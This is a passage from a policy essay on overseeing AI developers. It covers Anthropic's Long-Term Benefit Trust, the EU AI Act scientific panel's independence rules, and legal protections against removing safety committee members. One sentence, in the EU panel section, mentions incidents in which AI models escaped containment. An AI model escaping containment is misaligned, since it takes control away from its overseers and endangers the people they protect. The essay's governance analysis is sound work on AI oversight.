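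These exits also show how strict independence rules can exclude the people best qualified to oversee a developer, since governments, research institutes and the developers themselves want to hire them. If Anthropic had banned trustees from holding any other significant post, the Trust would probably have lost all its present members. Fontaine runs a think tank that works on national security, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Either might have to withdraw from a particular discussion, for example about a government contract. That would be workable because the Trust mostly chooses directors, and few of its decisions concern a single contract.

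### How others can change or override the trust

A trust that nobody could change would be very independent, but dangerous if its trustees were foolish or corrupt. Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and included what it called "failsafe" provisions. Most changes would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained board seats, since the company would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher.

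According to Morley and colleagues, trustees and directors could agree on amendments only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. That limit was sensible, because afterwards the trustees would have been agreeing on amendments with a board they had largely chosen.

The stockholders' threshold has changed over time:

| Period | How stockholders could change the trust |
|---|---|
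| Until November 2025 | 75% of the voting power, not counting Class T and nonvoting preferred stock, or an alternative route through majorities of the founders' and preferred stock |
| Charter of September 2026 | Converting Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes |
| After the November 2026 listing | The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement |

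The figures for the first period come from Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated fact-checking record, so they deserve less confidence than a charter would. For the second period, loops found nothing in the charter that let stockholders override the trust and inferred that the trust agreement must give them that power. This fits the lawyers' account that the trust agreement has its own amendment rules. In June, Fortune (2026) described an academic paper favoring Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

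The listing changed who could assemble such a supermajority. A company owned by the founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, and the publicly available Class A shares carry the other 49.9%. Outside investors can therefore no longer reach half of the general vote without the founders. Under a 75% rule like the earlier one, the founders would have needed another 24.9 points, or about half of the Class A votes.

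The founders' Class F share doesn't let them vote on the trust's own directors. Employees other than the founders hold Class E stock, which has no financial rights and votes only on a limited set of matters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Under the registration statement, however, Class E doesn't settle disputes among the founders. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on specified protections, so it seems to be more of an additional safeguard than a tie-breaker.

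Employees could serve as a second safeguard for the trust. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they may know more about a model's dangers than any trustee. But their managers report to the founders, and many own shares whose price a delay could hurt. At OpenAI in 2023, employees sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees could protect the trust from founders who had lost their staff's confidence, but would probably do less for it in a dispute between the trustees and the whole company.

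The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. According to KSL, the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so an outsider could not replace all the directors at once. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust's relative power should grow as the founders leave, though that may be many years away.

### Unpublished agreements and the right to sue

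In October 2026, loops reported that neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party was public. The voting agreement could matter as much as the trust agreement, because a voting agreement can bind a stockholder to elect particular people. The trust might therefore have promised to use some of its votes in a certain way. There is no evidence that it has, and such agreements are routine in private companies, but readers could not rule it out from the charter alone.

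A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue trustees for neglecting its purpose, so someone else must be able to. Morley and colleagues say that the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. They see it as a form of accountability, and it might be harmless in practice, since a court would ask only whether the trustees had broken the trust's rules. Still, the trustees are supposed to resist the same people who can sue them. An investor could sue trustees for caring too little about profit, while someone who feared a dangerous release would need to find a stockholder willing to bring the case. OpenAI made its commitments to two attorneys general, who at least represent the public.

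### Powerless, inexpert or dependent on character

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. The trust has since elected several directors, so it is not literally powerless. But there is no public sign that stockholders or founders objected to any of them, so these elections don't show whether the trust could prevail if they did. The founders' new share strengthens the objection in one way, because a small group of managers now holds much of the power that was once spread among investors.

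Mowshowitz complains instead that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The current trustees' backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics support this. Unlike Christiano, none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. The registration statement nevertheless lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. Of the three directors the trust had in place in October, one had run Netflix, one had run Novartis and one had worked in the White House.

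Anthropic could fairly answer that trustees choose directors and don't judge test results themselves. Bernanke has run an institution that must sometimes disappoint both markets and presidents, and that experience may be rarer than technical skill. Stubbs has spent a career deciding whether surprising data are real, which is close to deciding whether 4 answers in 200 are meaningful. But trustees who can't assess a candidate's technical judgment will have to ask someone else, and the easiest people to ask work at Anthropic. One trustee with experience testing frontier models would largely meet the objection.

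Frazier called selecting five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Every appointed body depends on its members' character to some degree, but the trust does so more than most because few of its published rules limit what trustees may do before, during or after their service.

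In 2023 Anthropic said that it was not ready to hold the trust out as an example for others to copy, and that it wanted to see how the experiment worked. It defends the founders' votes by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of these seven people, who have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but any founder who wanted to keep control could make the same argument.

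### What a statute could borrow

The separation of votes from profits is the most useful part of the design. A legislature could require that people with no financial stake in a developer choose its safety committee, with or without a special share. The ban on equity and profit sharing is also easy to copy, provided it extends to household members and to stakes in rivals and in the developer's large investors. The right to information is easy to copy too, but an outsider should settle disputes over what the company may withhold. The trustees should also be told before every major release.

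Trustees could choose their own successors, as long as someone outside the company chose the first group. The company could still comment on later candidates, in writing and in public. Someone outside the company should fill any seat that stays empty for more than, say, 90 days, since Anthropic's trust has left seats open for much longer.

The override is the feature of the Trust least worth copying. There must be some way to correct a bad trust, but a developer's founders and employees should not hold that power alone. A statute could require a regulator's consent to an override and delay it until any review already under way is finished, as with a change of committee members. A company could then get out of a trust that had failed, but could not use the override to avoid a particular decision. The law should also make the trust agreement and any voting agreement public, and let an attorney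 general enforce them.

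## The EU's scientific panel of independent experts on AI

Anthropic wrote the independence tests for its own trustees, while the European Union has put such tests into law for a panel of scientists rather than a company committee. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, on how to test and classify general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can also formally alert the office that a model may endanger people across the EU.

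Three documents set out who may serve on the panel. Article 68 of the AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*) contains the basic conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds details, and the Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) specified what candidates had to declare. The three documents don't match exactly, and officials have to interpret the differences.

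### The ban on current ties

Article 68 requires "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". The word "any" extends the test to a developer's rivals, which the stock exchange tests leave out. But the act defines a provider broadly, as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, even for free. A university that gives its students a chatbot under its own name could count as a provider, and a strict reading of the article might then exclude every professor there.

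Article 10 of the implementing regulation more specifically bars experts, during their term, from being employees of a provider or in a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". A biologist who pays €20 a month for ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI that is unlikely to affect her judgment, but a contract that pays her €50,000 a year to test its models probably would. It is unclear whether the qualification also applies to employees. If it does, the professor at the university with the chatbot could serve.

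The call for applications omits the qualification and bars anyone who has a job or contract with a provider, from the day they apply until the end of their term. Taken literally, this would exclude the biologist because of her subscription, along with most people who know enough about AI to be useful, but officials presumably interpret it more loosely.

None of the three documents automatically bars former employees, so someone could resign from a developer and apply to the panel a few days later. The regulation also has no cooling-off period for members who want to join a developer after they leave the panel, although they must still keep the panel's information confidential.

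The ban on jobs and contracts doesn't cover investors either, unless they are providers themselves, as Google and Microsoft are. A venture fund that owns part of a developer usually isn't a provider, so a partner in the fund could pass this test. So could someone who owns shares in a developer but has never worked for it.

### What candidates must declare

The declaration form covers many of the ties that the ban misses. Candidates use it to declare jobs, consulting, unpaid posts, legal work and seats on decision-making or advisory bodies from the past five years, at any organization with an interest in the panel's field. They also declare any support that they or their research institution received from such an organization in that period. Support includes grants, fellowships and non-monetary help, which would cover free computing from a developer.

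Candidates must list current investments in any one company that exceed €10,000 or carry at least 5% of its votes. They must also declare patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work could affect, and relevant interests of close family members. A final question covers anything else that could seem to undermine their independence.

| Candidate's tie | Automatic bar? | Must the candidate declare it? |
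|---|---|---|
| Works for a developer | Yes | Yes |
| Left a developer two years ago | No | Yes |
| Left a developer six years ago | No | Only under the final question |
| Belongs to a university laboratory that a developer funded last year | No | Yes |
| Owns €8,000 of a developer's shares | No | Only under the final question |
| Owns €2 million of a developer's shares | No | Yes |
| Has a spouse who works for a developer | No | Yes, if it could seem to undermine independence |
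| Has a sister who works for a developer | No | Only under the final question |

The form counts spouses, registered partners, children, stepchildren and parents as close family. It omits brothers and sisters, whom the American exchanges include.

Candidates must also declare a grant from a foundation that wants AI development to slow down, because the form's question on research support covers nonprofits. They must also declare any position in which they "represented interests or defended an opinion" in the field. The head of a campaign to pause AI would have to declare that role, but someone who had only posted opinions online probably would not have to declare them. The disclosure rule suggested earlier for an American statute would make a similar distinction.

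### What officials decide

A declared tie doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate. Commission officials review each form for a conflict of interest, which the call defines as an interest that may compromise a person's independence or "be reasonably perceived to compromise" it. Like the American standard for auditors, this definition covers appearances as well as actual bias. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings, drafts or votes.

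The call gives officials no scale for weighing one tie against another. If a candidate owned €2 million of shares in a company, officials could reject them, let them serve but not vote on that company, or decide that there was no conflict. Candidates can't predict the result under such a catch-all standard.

Members must update their declarations before they are appointed and whenever their circumstances change. The form mentions "upcoming activities", so a member who had accepted a job at a developer would have to report it. It is less clear whether a member would have to report talks about a possible job.

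The Commission publishes members' declarations, so journalists and developers can check them. But the regulation does not require it to publish its reasons for accepting a tie or the restrictions it has imposed. A reader might learn that a member owns shares in a developer but not whether that member takes part in the panel's work on that developer. A published waiver of the kind American law requires for drug advisers would provide that information.

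### How the Commission chose 60 people

The regulation allows up to 60 experts. After consulting the member states' AI Board, the Commission decided to appoint all 60. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These range from testing for dangerous capabilities to measuring the computing power used in training.

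Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have one to three nationals on the panel, if qualified people apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. At least four fifths of the members must come from these countries. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, criticized the national quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). He reported that hundreds of people had applied, but doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced models. He wrote that member states had pressed for the quotas when the regulation needed their approval, and urged the Commission to use the exceptions.

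The call ran from June 16 to September 14, 2025, and the Commission announced the members on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's list of members includes at least one national of every EU country but none of Liechtenstein. Of the 60 members, 49 count toward the four-fifths rule, one more than the minimum. Most members work at universities, and the rest work in research, civil society or organizations linked to the public sector.

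Members serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms without limit. The Commission also appoints one member as chair, on the panel's recommendation. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair.

The panel's independence already matters to particular companies. Since October, the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

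### Members' ties

Miles Brundage's appointment shows how officials have used their discretion. He left OpenAI in October 2024, less than a year before applications closed. The Commission appointed him even though he would have had to declare that job. Under the American stock exchange rules, he could not count as an independent director of OpenAI until October 2027.

Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. His case points to a gap in the ban on contracts, which mentions the expert but not the expert's employer. The head of a testing firm might have no personal contract with a developer that provides 30% of the firm's income. Officials could still find a conflict of interest, but only by using their judgment.

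The rules limit how many members can share a nationality, but not how many can share an employer or funder. The University of Cambridge lists three members from its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, including the chair, and two more who used to belong to it. The five are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, so the nationality limit doesn't prevent this overlap. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced three other members, who are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese. The UN's AI panel, by contrast, allows at most two members from the same institution.

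A few colleagues can't control the result on a panel of 60, and good research centers will produce several strong candidates. On a committee of five, though, three colleagues would be a majority.

The questions about funding and outlook discussed earlier apply to members from AI safety organizations, such as Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS announced his appointment in *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). A nonprofit like CAIS may have strong views on AI risk, but it isn't a provider, so Article 68 doesn't exclude its staff.

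### Whether to eliminate conflicts or manage them

The main dispute over members' ties arose before the Commission had appointed anyone. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), that AI companies had spent years funding universities and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. The council concluded that the Commission had to eliminate conflicts of interest on the panel because it could not manage them.

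It also gave a practical reason, warning that developers could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. It cited a 2024 judgment in D&A Pharma's case against the Commission and the European Medicines Agency. By this argument, lenient rules could help developers, because an expert's tie to one company would give another company grounds to challenge a decision it disliked.

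Zenner took nearly the opposite view. He wrote that the best experts often have research grants or testing contracts from industry, which need not be a problem if enough members have no such ties and the panel as a whole is impartial. He particularly wanted outside evaluators who had themselves found risks in models, and younger people with current technical knowledge.

The council and Zenner disagree partly about how scarce unconnected experts are. The council thought the Commission would easily find enough of them, since European governments fund so much academic research. There is some support for this in the number of applicants and in the Commission's filling every seat under a rule against current jobs and contracts with providers. But nobody has published how many applicants were both highly qualified and free of ties, and a law professor who is well suited to the panel might not be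 able to judge a virus test. The members include former employees and outside testers, which suggests that the Commission ended up closer to Zenner's position. There seems to have been no prominent public dispute about individual members since their appointment.

The council suggested that experts with conflicts of interest could join the Advisory Forum instead. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), this separate body gives the Commission advice from industry, civil society and academia. Its members have much the same role as the non-voting advisers suggested earlier for a safety committee.

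### Applying the rules inside a company

Some of the panel's rules would not work if a legislature copied them unchanged for developer safety committees. A ban on any contract with a provider, for example, would disqualify committee members, because they normally have a contract with the developer that sets their fee and their duty of confidentiality. A statute would have to exempt this contract or have a public fund employ the members.

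Restrictions on individual members also work better on a large panel. For each task, the Commission can appoint one member to lead the work and two to contribute, taking conflicts of interest into account. Only those three may see documents that the Commission obtains from a developer at the panel's request. If an expert on cyberattacks has a tie to OpenAI, the Commission can give the OpenAI task to another member. But a company's committee has perhaps five members, who all need to read the same developer's test results.

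A biased member can also do less harm on the panel than on a developer's safety committee. If the panel's members learned that a new model gave 4 dangerous answers in 200, at least 31 of the 60 would have to vote for a formal alert. The AI Office would then have two weeks to decide what to do, so the panel could not stop a launch planned for the next few days. One vote can decide whether a five-member committee with the power to halt a release uses it, which justifies turning some of the panel's disclosure rules into bans for committee members, above all the rule on shares.

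Leaving so much to officials is reasonable when they work for a public body with no share in a developer's profits. If the same wording were used for a company's committee, a regulator rather than the developer would have to apply it.

Even a public body can put pressure on the experts it appoints. Article 68 forbids members to seek or take instructions from anyone, including the Commission. But the Commission chooses them, decides whether to renew their terms, and can dismiss them if they stop meeting the independence or confidentiality rules. The call also allows dismissal if a member is no longer able to contribute effectively, which is a vaguer ground. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative. A member who wants more paid work therefore has some reason to avoid embarrassing the office.

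Two of the panel's procedures would be easy to copy. The first is an open call, which lets experts apply even if a developer's leaders have never met them or would not have invited them. The second is a reserve list of applicants who meet the criteria but don't get a seat, from which the Commission can replace a member who is dismissed. A regulator could keep a similar list for each safety committee, so that a developer could not delay filling a seat by claiming it was still looking for someone qualified.

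## Fixed terms, removal and protection from retaliation

An expert who passes every test of independence can still be removed for acting independently. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive tried to remove a director who had criticized the company, and she lost her seat after the board tried and failed to dismiss him.

### Helen Toner and Sam Altman

In October 2023 Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how companies and governments can show that they mean what they say about AI. The paper linked the launch of ChatGPT to "frantic corner-cutting" and was more favorable to Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot.

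Sam Altman objected to a paper co-written by Helen Toner, an OpenAI director. The New York Times reported that he told colleagues that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight, and that the paper was damaging while the FTC was investigating OpenAI. He then tried to have her removed. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had no shareholders, so he had to persuade other directors. The board had shrunk from nine members to six that year, so four votes were presumably enough.

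The participants disagree about what happened next. Toner said on The TED AI Show podcast in 2024 that Altman lied to other directors to push her out, and that directors were already talking seriously about dismissing him. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that Altman had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate the board. The law firm that later reviewed Altman's dismissal found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct did not require them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of that review.

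Several of them testified under oath in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit. Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and described a pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Altman testified that the board gave him little justification beyond a claim that he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026).

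According to this testimony, the concerns predated the attempt to remove Toner, which makes it hard to see the dismissal as mere revenge for that attempt. But the jury decided the case on timing, so it didn't have to choose between the accounts.

OpenAI's board lost because of pressure that no rule on removal covers. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley gave up their board seats.

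### Five ways to lose a seat

Suppose a five-member committee votes three to two to delay Monday's release by six weeks. The developer's leaders could change that result in several ways.

Removing a member from the board is the most visible way to end or dilute their influence on the committee. If only directors may serve on the committee, the member loses both seats. The board could instead keep the member as a director but give the committee seat to someone else, which takes one meeting and may attract no attention. If a term is about to end, the appointer can decline to renew it. Enlarging the committee removes nobody, but two new members who favor release turn a 3–2 vote for delay into a 4–3 vote for release. Colleagues, investors or employees can also make the seat so unpleasant that the member resigns.

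If a statute blocks only one of these, a determined developer will turn to the others. The statute needs to fix the number of committee seats as well as protect the members.

### Delaware's default

Under section 141(k) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the holders of a majority of the votes can remove most directors at any time without giving a reason. Directors at an ordinary company cannot remove each other from the board, but they can usually change who sits on a committee. A chief executive who wants a strict member off the safety committee therefore needs only the board's support.

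A company can make directors harder to remove by staggering its board, or dividing the directors into two or three groups whose terms end in different years. Shareholders can then remove a director only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. A company that elects all its directors every year generally can't adopt the for-cause rule, as the Court of Chancery held in *In re VAALCO Energy* (2015).

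The statute doesn't define cause. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), the same court held that failing to cooperate with the president's plans was not cause, but that a planned scheme of harassment could be. The directors also had a right to know the charges and answer them. This precedent helps a member who votes for delay more than one who keeps demanding raw test results, since a developer might call those demands harassment. A safety statute should define cause narrowly and state that votes, questions and requests for records never count as cause.

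Class votes offer a different protection. Under section 141(k), if a class of stock elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Anthropic's founders therefore can't use their votes to remove the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects unless there is cause. Unless Anthropic's charter provides otherwise, shareholders as a whole might still remove one of those directors for cause, and the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so the definition of cause could matter a great deal.

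### Short renewable terms or one long term

A short term limits the damage from a bad appointment. It also lets the appointer replace a member whose knowledge has gone out of date, which can happen within a couple of years in AI. The EU's scientific panel uses two-year terms, and Anthropic's trustees serve for one year at a time.

Members who want another term must keep their appointers happy. A member who earns $300,000 a year and hopes for a second three-year term has $900,000 at stake in the renewal. Judges seem to respond to such incentives. In *The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting* (2009), Joanna Shepherd found that American state supreme court judges tended to vote the way that those deciding whether to retain them preferred. She found little of this among judges with permanent tenure or in their last term before mandatory retirement. Safety reviewers do different work,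 but like judges they have to decide against people who may control their future.

Some public bodies remove the problem by allowing only one long term. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and cannot serve again, and the head of the U.S. Government Accountability Office serves fifteen. Fifteen years would be far too long for a committee on AI models. A single five-year term, with one of five seats opening each year, seems more sensible. An appointer would then need three years to fill a majority of the seats.

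A member who can't be reappointed, however, will start looking for another job near the end of the term, quite possibly at the developer, so a single-term rule works only together with a cooling-off period. The law also has to cover what happens if the seat is still unfilled when the term ends. If the old member stays on until a successor arrives, the appointer can end that member's service at any time by naming one, and the member loses the security of a fixed term. Letting an outsider fill the seat after 90 days, as suggested for trustees, would limit this problem.

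### The Facebook order

The FTC (2019) order against Facebook protects members of the board's privacy committee from two kinds of removal. The board can remove a member from the committee only if the independent nominating committee recommends it. To remove a member from the board "solely for reasons related to actions taken in good faith" on the committee, the company needs two-thirds of the shareholder votes. The charter amendment attached to the order gives that vote to shareholders, although an FTC press release mentions a supermajority of the board.

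Mark Zuckerberg then held about 58% of the votes, so he would have needed roughly a fifth of the rest to reach a two-thirds majority. Delaware law allows a company to require such a supermajority in its charter, but not through its bylaws alone, as the Court of Chancery ruled in *Frechter v. Zier* (2017).

The order also requires the same two-thirds vote if the company gives another reason for removing a member but intends to get around the rule. Someone still has to prove that intention. A controlling shareholder could point to poor attendance or a quarrel with colleagues, and a court might find that the member's committee work was one reason among several. The word "solely" could then put the removal outside the rule. A safety statute could avoid arguments about motive by requiring a two-thirds vote for every removal.

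The nominating committee controls appointments, including renewals and new seats, which gives broader protection than most for-cause rules. No removal dispute under the order seems to have become public, so it is unknown how well the order would protect a member in one.

### Data protection officers in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer, who checks how they handle personal data. Under Article 38(3), the organization may not instruct the officer how to do that job, and may not dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. In their guidance, European regulators count blocking a promotion or withholding a benefit as a penalty, and even threatening to do so.

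A ban on dismissing people for doing their job also depends on motive. Leistritz, a German company, employed a head of legal affairs who was also its data protection officer. In July 2018, a few months after the appointment, it gave the officer notice, saying it was outsourcing its legal and data protection work. Article 38(3) of the GDPR might not have helped, since a reorganization isn't obviously a punishment for data protection work. German law goes further, allowing an employer to dismiss a compulsory data protection officer only for just cause, which normally requires serious grounds.

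In *Leistritz* (2022), a company argued that a national law giving data protection officers extra protection from dismissal conflicted with EU law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries may apply this protection even to dismissals unrelated to the officer's work. But national law must not keep in office someone who no longer has the necessary qualities or doesn't do the job properly.

A safety committee member who stops reading the test results should be removed, however independent they are. The harder question is who decides that a member has stopped doing the job. On this point, the EU's rules for its own institutions are better than the GDPR's rules for companies. The institutions' data protection officers serve terms of three to five years, and an institution can dismiss one only with the consent of an outside authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor.

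### Outside directors at defense contractors

American law already places government-approved overseers inside private companies. When a foreign owner controls a firm that does classified work, the government has to stop the owner from reaching the secrets or disrupting the work, and 32 CFR 117.11 offers several arrangements for doing so. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps its rights and outside directors monitor its decisions, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Mitigation Agreements*. Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its voting rights to American proxy holders.

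New outside directors and proxy holders must be "completely disinterested individuals with no prior involvement" with the firm, its affiliates or the owner. They join a permanent security committee of the board. Management needs the agreement of the committee's chair to replace the firm's security officer. The chair also reports to the government each year on changes of key board members and the reasons for them.

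Section 117.11 has no rule on removal, so the rule comes from the agreements. The template in DCSA's *Proxy Agreement* generally lets the owner remove a proxy holder only for gross negligence or willful misconduct. The owner must give the agency 20 days' notice, and the removal takes effect only when a qualified successor is in place. For a safety committee, that last condition may matter more than the definition of misconduct, because a member the developer wants to remove can keep voting until the successor takes over.

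Outside directors and proxy holders usually serve renewable five-year terms, according to *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018), a paper from the Defense Security Service, now the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The agency can withdraw its approval of anyone who no longer does the job effectively, but it promises advance notice and a chance to respond. It also expected to reject most candidates who already sat on more than three other boards.

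Protection this strong has drawbacks. Brower and Capito (2025), in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, describe how hard it is for companies to remove a problematic outside director, who may complain to the government about improper control. Some of these directors are surely just difficult. But an overseer would be of little use to the government if the company could quietly remove them before they complained.

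Contractors accept these terms because they would otherwise lose access to classified work. A safety statute would need a similarly simple sanction, such as a ban on releasing a model while the committee lacks its full number of qualified members.

| Way to lose the seat | Facebook's privacy committee | GDPR data protection officer | Proxy holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Two-thirds of shareholder votes, if for good-faith committee work | Not for doing the job; in Germany, only for just cause | Generally only for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
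| Loss of the committee seat alone | Nominating committee must recommend it | Does not apply | Proxy holders sit on the security committee unless the agency agrees otherwise |
| Non-renewal | Nominating committee recommends board candidates | No specific rule | Agency must approve any successor |
| Enlargement | Nominating committee must recommend new members | Does not apply | Agency must approve new proxy holders |
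| Pressure to resign | No specific rule | Penalties banned | Government receives the reasons for changes |

### The shareholders' objection

Shareholders pay for an overseer's mistakes, so they have a serious claim to the power to remove that overseer. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School make this case in a paper that Gioino describes. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost $20 to $26 billion in market value over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights in Israel, which the directors had tried to prevent.

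Fried thinks OpenAI's directors defeated their own purpose in the same way in 2023, because Altman stayed and the directors who had worried about safety left. He prefers Anthropic's trust, which investors could end, because he expects that overseers who fear removal will not go too far.

The Ben & Jerry's losses probably overstate the directors' effect. Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 after its unpopular attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business. A safety committee would also have narrower power than those directors, since it could hold up a release but not take political positions for the company.

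Fried's argument about restraint is harder to answer, because an overseer who loses nothing by being wrong may become careless or self-important. But the fear of removal discourages members from making decisions that cost shareholders money, such as a six-week delay. Shareholders can't speak for the people a pathogen might kill, and investors who buy shares after a statute takes effect know about the committee and can pay less for them.

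A better way to protect shareholders is to let them challenge the decision instead of the member who made it. The developer could appeal a delay to a regulator or court, which would have to rule within, say, three weeks. Shareholders could also ask a court to remove a member for misconduct. Delaware's section 225(c) already lets its Court of Chancery remove directors who have committed certain felonies or breached their duty of loyalty, once another court has established the felony or breach.

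### One state's law and another state's company

Most large AI developers work in California, but many are Delaware corporations. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court relied on this doctrine when it refused to apply a California rule on shareholder votes to a Delaware company.

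California has nevertheless tried to regulate the boards of companies based there. A 2018 law, SB 826, required listed companies headquartered in the state to have women on their boards, and a 2020 law, AB 979, required them to have directors from underrepresented communities. Both laws applied even to companies incorporated elsewhere. Judges in Los Angeles struck down both in 2022 for violating the state constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and a federal judge also ruled against AB 979 in 2023.

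A rule against owning the developer's shares doesn't classify people by sex or race, so those rulings pose little threat to it. But they rested on equality grounds and did not settle whether California may set qualifications for the directors of a Delaware company. A California law letting shareholders remove a director only for cause would directly contradict section 141(k), which would probably prevail, at least in Delaware's courts.

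A state has stronger legal authority when it regulates what a company sells within its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever farmers had raised them. A state could similarly forbid a developer to offer a new frontier model there unless a qualified committee has approved it. Shareholders could still remove a director under Delaware law, but the developer would then have to wait for a qualified successor before offering a new model in that state. Developers would argue that such a law really regulates their boards, and the analogy with pork is imperfect. Placing the committee outside the board would weaken that argument.

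Congress faces no such obstacle, as it showed when it imposed audit committee rules on listed companies. It has a different constitutional problem.

### The president's removal power after Slaughter

President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the FTC, in March 2025 without citing any of the statute's grounds for removal. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC members from removal. Officials who exercise the president's executive power must now generally be removable at will.

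Under the Court's ruling, executive power includes making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in the government's name. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), similar removal protections at dozens of other agencies now look precarious. The ruling left open whether lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head can have such protections.

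Whether the ruling reaches a safety committee probably depends on who appoints its members and what they can do:

- If the developer or a private trust appoints members who decide only about that developer's products, they are most likely private persons. The president can't dismiss a company's audit committee, although federal law requires the committee to exist.
- If a federal official appoints members and a federal statute lets them block a release, they look much more like federal officers. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the Court treated members of the PCAOB, the audit regulator, as officers even though Congress had called it a private body, and struck down part of their protection.
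- If a state appoints them under state law, *Slaughter* does not apply, because it concerns only the federal executive. The state's own constitution may still give its governor some control.

The opinion somewhat supports the private design. It notes that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and mentions the Boy Scouts as a body with a congressional charter. Purely advisory members might also fall outside the rule, but a committee that can only advise is much weaker.

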